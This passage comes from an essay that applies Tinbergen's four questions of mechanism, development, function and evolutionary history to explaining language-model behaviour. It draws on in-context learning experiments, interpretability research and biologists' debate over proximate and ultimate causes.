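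The researchers went back to several checkpoints to test whether the clusters were two stages of one process, with some runs slower than others. Networks near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others moved to the cluster that generalised better. So runs that differ only in their random choices can stay in different clusters. This is good evidence of a lasting difference in behaviour, but weaker evidence that the networks use different algorithms. Showing that would require tracing their circuits.

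Mechanism and function separate more easily. Bergman and Beehner point out that selection for a long neck in giraffes works the same way whether the neck has extra vertebrae or longer ones. Likewise, transformers and Mamba can both lower their loss by learning regression in context, though Mamba does so without storing keys and values. The current utility of a behavior can also vary while its mechanism stays fixed. The protein model ESM2, for example, copies repeats in the same way whether or not this helps its users.

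There is less evidence that mechanism and phylogeny have separate answers. Gibson and colleagues found two circuits in one design, so the same design can have different mechanisms. We would also want to find the same circuit in architectures with separate origins. Induction heads form in many transformers that inherited no weights from one another, but these models all inherited the attention layer that makes such heads possible. Researchers have compared unrelated architectures mostly by accuracy rather than by circuit.

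Function and phylogeny overlap partly because Tinbergen's question about evolution covered both the sequence of ancestral forms and the selection that favoured them. Bergman and Beehner consider this one of his greatest mistakes. If phylogeny covers only the sequence, customer demand for models that follow examples belongs under function, and the earlier designs that led to those models belong under phylogeny. A clean test of this separation would compare what the use of examples is for in several models fine-tuned from one base for different purposes. The family trees on Hugging Face include many such models, but so far the evidence about them comes from licences and documentation.

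### Selection that shapes what it selects

The remaining difficult pair in the table is ontogeny and function. Bergman and Beehner use an analogy to explain how the two differ in animals. Stones of many sizes pass through a series of sieves, and someone then takes a stone from one of the sorted piles and asks why it is that size. One answer is the breakage and erosion that gave the stone its size. Another is the mesh of the sieves, which explains why the pile contains stones of that size. The sieves sort the stones without making any of them smaller, and natural selection similarly sorts variants that mutation and recombination have produced.

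They note that some filters change what passes through them. A potato ricer, for example, presses a potato into strands the width of its holes. Gradient descent works this way, unlike natural selection.

The loss sets the size and direction of every change to a network's weights, rather than choosing between finished networks, so the network's earlier effects on the loss are among the direct causes of its present weights. A sparrow's song develops over months, but selection on singing acted over many generations, so one bird's life contains little evidence of what song was selected for. In a network, development and selection both happen in the same training run, so two networks with identical training histories must have the same selected effects.

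The questions about ontogeny and selected effect still have different answers. A weight that never affected the output has an ontogeny but no selected effect. If a weight rose because larger values improved the predictions, a record of its values shows the increase but not which predictions improved. To learn that, a researcher would have to change the data or disable the weight at various points in training.

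The case for the opposite direction is stronger. In Ku and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on small and large sets of characters all ended up relying on the context, which lowered their loss, but only those trained on the small set relied on stored labels first. Current utility can also differ when ontogeny is the same, since two people can use one trained model for different purposes.

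### Why "blue"?

So far the tests have compared whole networks, but people more often ask about a single answer. Suppose a prompt pairs invented words with colours, "dornip red, veltch blue, veltch", and the model correctly continues with "blue". "Why did it do that?" could refer to several facts, and we can separate them by stating what we are comparing each one with. Whatever is the same on both sides of a comparison can't explain the difference.

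| Fact to explain | Comparison | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is "blue" and not "red" | The same model, with "veltch red" in the prompt | The pairing in the context and the heads that retrieve it |
| This model uses the examples instead of guessing | An early checkpoint with the same prompt | The training that formed those heads (ontogeny) |
| Models of this design can learn to use examples on data where others fail | Recurrent networks trained on the same data | The attention layer inherited from earlier designs (phylogeny) |
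| Training strengthened this circuit | Training data in which earlier text does not help to predict later text | The circuit's past effect on the loss (function as selected effect) |

Training can't explain the first fact, because the model has the same training whether the prompt pairs veltch with blue or with red. The pairing can't explain the second, because the early checkpoint gets the same prompt and still guesses. The third fact is about a line of designs, and the fourth is about the course of a training run. Each comparison is an experiment that someone could run, and Chan and colleagues have run the third on their image-labelling task. Once we specify the comparison, people who give these four answers aren't disagreeing.

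*The proximate-ultimate distinction and the active role of the organism in evolution* reports that defenders of Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes similarly value it because they think it helps biologists form different kinds of question. We can use the comparisons in the table for the same purpose without deciding which causes are ultimate.

### The same tokens as input and as history

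The first row still combines two answers, one about the model's present state and one about its history. The model continues with "blue" because its stored keys and values contain the pairing of veltch with blue, and also because the instance read "veltch blue" a moment ago. The comparison with "veltch red" does not separate these answers, since changing the prompt changes both the present state and the history.

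We can try splitting the question into why this state leads to "blue" and why the instance is in this state. The second question is hard to answer for a sparrow, and Marler had to raise birds in isolation to do it. For the veltch prompt, anyone can answer it by rereading the prompt, and the answer adds nothing to a full description of the state.

The test for pairs gives an uneven result here. The history can vary while the state stays fixed. Suppose the model wrote "veltch blue" in an earlier turn of one conversation, and in another a developer typed the same tokens into the model's turn. The tokens are identical, so the keys and values are identical, and the model gives the same probabilities for the next word. Similarly, a linear attention layer that only adds each pair to a table ends in the same state whichever pair it reads first. In both cases, the difference in history has no effect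 on the answer.

There is no case in the opposite direction for an ordinary transformer, because the same weights and the same sequence of tokens produce the same stored keys and values, unless the software has discarded some of them.

One response is to count the earlier text as part of the model's surroundings. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, treat language models as conversational agents whose environment is the conversation. They say researchers studying a model's behaviour should vary the context window, which holds the earlier messages, along with prompts, available tools, and the weights and fixed instructions. On this view, the model responds to the veltch pairing in its environment as a sparrow responds to a rival singing nearby, so the explanation belongs under mechanism.

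That seems right for veltch, but it leaves something out when an instance helped to create its own surroundings. Suppose the model first guesses "red", the user replies that veltch is blue, and ten messages later the model answers "blue". The correction is now part of the input, and we can't explain why it is there without mentioning the earlier guess. The notes of the island agents are a much larger example. Ontogeny becomes a separate question from mechanism when what the instance did earlier affected what it later read. For a single lookup from a prompt that someone else wrote, the two questions have practically the same answer.

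### The same facts by two routes

A model can get a fact from its context or from training. If the source made no difference to what the model could do with the fact, we could describe what the model knows without considering where the knowledge came from. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether the source matters, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either put a set of facts in the model's context or fine-tuned the model on them, then asked questions that required it to go beyond the wording it had seen.

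One set, from earlier research by Berglund and colleagues, described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description, while for another the examples included both orders. The researchers then gave the model descriptions from the first group and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was right nearly every time with all the examples in its context, but almost never after fine-tuning on them, because it then preferred names that had followed a description during training.

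In another set, they used real facts to build a structure of 110 categories of animals and objects, then replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with invented words so that the model could not have learned the answers beforehand. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". From "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", the model had to infer that gruds are rony. It also had to reverse statements, such as turning "gruds are a type of abmes" into "abmes include gruds".

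The model again did better with the facts in context, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning alone now did better than chance on reversals, possibly because related facts offered another way to reach the answer. If the training text says that eagles are birds and that eagles have wings, a model may associate eagles with birds in both directions. Having the facts in context hardly helped when the only fact the model had learned about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

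The route by which information reaches the model therefore affects its behaviour, at least for this model. But the experiment does not vary ontogeny while holding the mechanism fixed, because the route also affects where the information ends up. Attention can draw on the original sentences when they are in the context, but after training on them the model has only the changes they made to its weights. The experiment shows that origin predicts behaviour, but not how much of the difference a full description of the present mechanism would also predict.

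Fine-tuning can also close the gap. Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the facts in its context, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrities, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the model with the facts in context, and on many tests with invented words it did better. So knowledge in the weights can support reversals. Whether it does depends on how the training text states the facts, so "learned in training" is too coarse a description of ontogeny to predict what a model can infer.

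The comparison was slightly uneven because, for the largest sets, the researchers put only about an eighth of the documents in the context, as longer contexts caused interference. Many facts appeared in more than one document, so the model probably lost less information than that fraction suggests. Any loss would have put learning from context at a disadvantage, yet it still did better than fine-tuning. The researchers tested only one model, from 2024, and none of the newer ones that write out their reasoning. Writing out a reversal before answering might also help a fine-tuned model.

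### Can we ignore a mechanism's history?

If origin predicts behaviour, perhaps nobody should study mechanisms without studying origin too. Saphra argues for something close to this, and she calls research that ignores how training produced the finished network "interpretability creationism". A component of the network may be a leftover, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that the network does not use. A researcher who finds a neat pattern in it may wrongly credit it with a purpose, much as people once believed that birds fed cuckoo chicks out of hospitality.

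One of her examples is that language models tend to give similar vectors to words that are closely linked in a sentence's grammatical structure. This may mean that the model groups words into phrases, or only that such words often occur together, as "football" and "match" do. It is hard to tell which from the vectors alone. But models mostly encode local patterns early in training, and later learn longer connections more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. We would expect this sequence if the model groups words into phrases.

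The induction heads that remain after in-context learning fades in Singh and colleagues' networks support her view even more strongly, because someone who saw only the finished network would probably misinterpret them. However, researchers settled the question by swapping the labels in the context. The network's history helped them choose that test, but the test itself requires only the finished network.

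Saphra's argument is about evidence. Ontogeny can help us choose between rival accounts of a mechanism, which the independence claim allows, but the correct account still describes what the network does now. She also grants that simple claims, such as that certain units become active when a certain property is present, need no training record. Causal claims, she agrees, require experiments as well as observation.

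A more fundamental criticism comes from evolutionary biology. In *More on how and why*, Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012) argue that Mayr's division into proximate and ultimate causes led many biologists to believe that development is irrelevant to evolution. They propose thinking in terms of reciprocal causation, in which one process affects a second, which in turn affects the first. For example, peahens' preferences affect which peacocks breed, and so which tails are common in the next generation. The tails in turn affect which preferences lead to successful offspring. Since a preference that develops during one bird's life is a source of selection, explaining the tail by selection requires mentioning development.

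Scholl and Pigliucci (2014), in *The proximate–ultimate distinction and evolutionary developmental biology*, reply to this kind of criticism that the distinction is a matter of abstraction and was never a claim that such interactions do not occur. A complete causal model of evolutionary change would include the interactions, but a particular explanation leaves out those that make no difference to the fact it explains. Critics therefore have to show why development in particular matters to an evolutionary question, not just that some interaction exists. Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, go further and claim that Laland and colleagues rely on the distinction they reject.

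Laland and colleagues had written that Mayr's division made development "someone else's problem" for evolutionary biologists. Konner (2021), in *Nine Levels of Explanation*, replies that this is a straw man, because Mayr wrote about development at length. For instance, Mayr asked why a mammal's neck develops through structures like gill arches instead of forming directly, and answered that the embryo at each stage, together with its genes, directs the next. Konner's reply defends Mayr better than it defends the many biologists who read him as Laland and colleagues describe.

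The dispute leaves Tinbergen's questions mostly intact. Replying to their critics, Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2013) say that clear distinctions between cause, function and evolutionary history are important and that biologists can make them without Mayr's terms. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, also recommends dropping "ultimate cause", because biologists use it to mean both historical rather than immediate causes and function rather than mechanism.

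Reciprocal causation is easy to find in language models. A model that follows examples well encourages people to write prompts with examples. Developers may then train on such prompts, and the next version follows examples better. Within a single training run the loop is much shorter, because the network's output at each step affects the weights that produce its next output. But nothing causes itself if we write the steps out in order, since the weights at step 1 affect the loss at step 1, which affects the weights at step 2. Mechanism concerns how the weights at one step produce an output, and ontogeny concerns the whole series. Scholl and Pigliucci's reply works well here, because the loop connects the answers but we can still ask for one at a time.

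### Repairing the scheme

In his 1963 paper, Tinbergen called his four-question classification "pragmatic rather than logical". Later authors have suggested several ways to tidy it, some of which deal with adaptation in context better than others.

Bergman and Beehner reduce the four questions to two, one about the causes that come before a behaviour and one about the consequences that follow it. Mechanism, development and evolution then lie on one continuous time scale, and a researcher chooses how far back to look. Bergman and Beehner found much the same idea in a note Tinbergen wrote for a 1972 collection of his papers. Their scheme suits the veltch prompt because nobody has to decide whether reading "veltch blue" was an input or part of the model's history. Reading it was a cause that came a fraction of a second before the answer, and training was an earlier cause.

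However, time alone is a poor guide to what changed. The island agents kept notes for 30 hours, longer than many fine-tuning runs last, but the notes affected one agent, while fine-tuning affects every later instance of the model. Separating causes from consequences also suits animals better than networks. Bergman and Beehner say that a trait's past consequences do not cause the trait in an individual, but in a training run they do.

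In *Tribute to Tinbergen*, Taborsky considers treating the four questions as separate levels a logical error, because development has a mechanism, affects survival, and itself evolves. He replaces the scheme with a table of four cells. Two cells cover the fitness effects and underlying machinery of an animal's observable traits, and the other two cover the evolution of its genes and their interaction with the environment. Development becomes a further dimension, so biologists can ask all four questions about a nestling and again about the adult.

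This works well for training, where it means asking at each checkpoint how the network works and what its circuits contribute, as Saphra also recommends. The same approach could apply to each position in a long context. But nobody can fill in the row for genes without first deciding whether a model's weights correspond to genes or to a brain.

Konner adds levels instead. He keeps Mayr's ultimate and proximate causes and places a group of intermediate ones between them:

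- ultimate: phylogeny, natural selection and the genome;
- intermediate: maturation, the effects of sensitive periods in early life, and routine effects of the environment;
- proximate: hormones and metabolism, neural circuits, and the stimuli that trigger the behaviour.

His scheme usefully separates a stimulus from the circuit that responds to it, which Tinbergen had combined under causation. For the veltch prompt, it distinguishes the pairing in the context from the attention heads that retrieve it. The extra levels make the borders more precise, but the examples in a prompt could still count either as a triggering stimulus or as a routine effect of the environment, so it remains unclear whether they belong in the proximate or the intermediate group.

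A fourth option extends Taborsky's idea and keeps Tinbergen's questions unchanged. We first name the individual, then ask all four questions about it, and start again if we switch to another.

| Question | An instance as the individual | A set of weights as the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How its context and notes lead to this answer | How its circuits make use of any context |
| Ontogeny | What it has read, done and recorded | The training run |
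| Function | What a note or stored pairing does for it now, or the function it derives from the circuit that made it | What a circuit did to lower the loss, or what it does for users now |
| Phylogeny | The training of its weights, and any instance whose files it received | Earlier designs and datasets, and any parent model |

The training run appears twice, under phylogeny for the instance and under ontogeny for the weights. This is the overlap that Miconi described, and it causes no confusion as long as we don't switch columns in the middle of an explanation. Keeping both columns means we don't have to settle on one of the two views of training. It also makes room for the island agents' notes, which have no place in Tinbergen's scheme if the weights are the only individual.

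The drawback is that people have to do more work before they can ask anything, which is hardly worthwhile for a simple question. Bergman and Beehner's time scale is quicker for "why blue?" and loses nothing. The fourth option is more useful for an agent that has run for days, when a developer wants to know whether a bad habit comes from its training or from something it wrote down on the first afternoon. The difference matters because the developer can delete a note in a minute but may have to retrain the model to change its weights.
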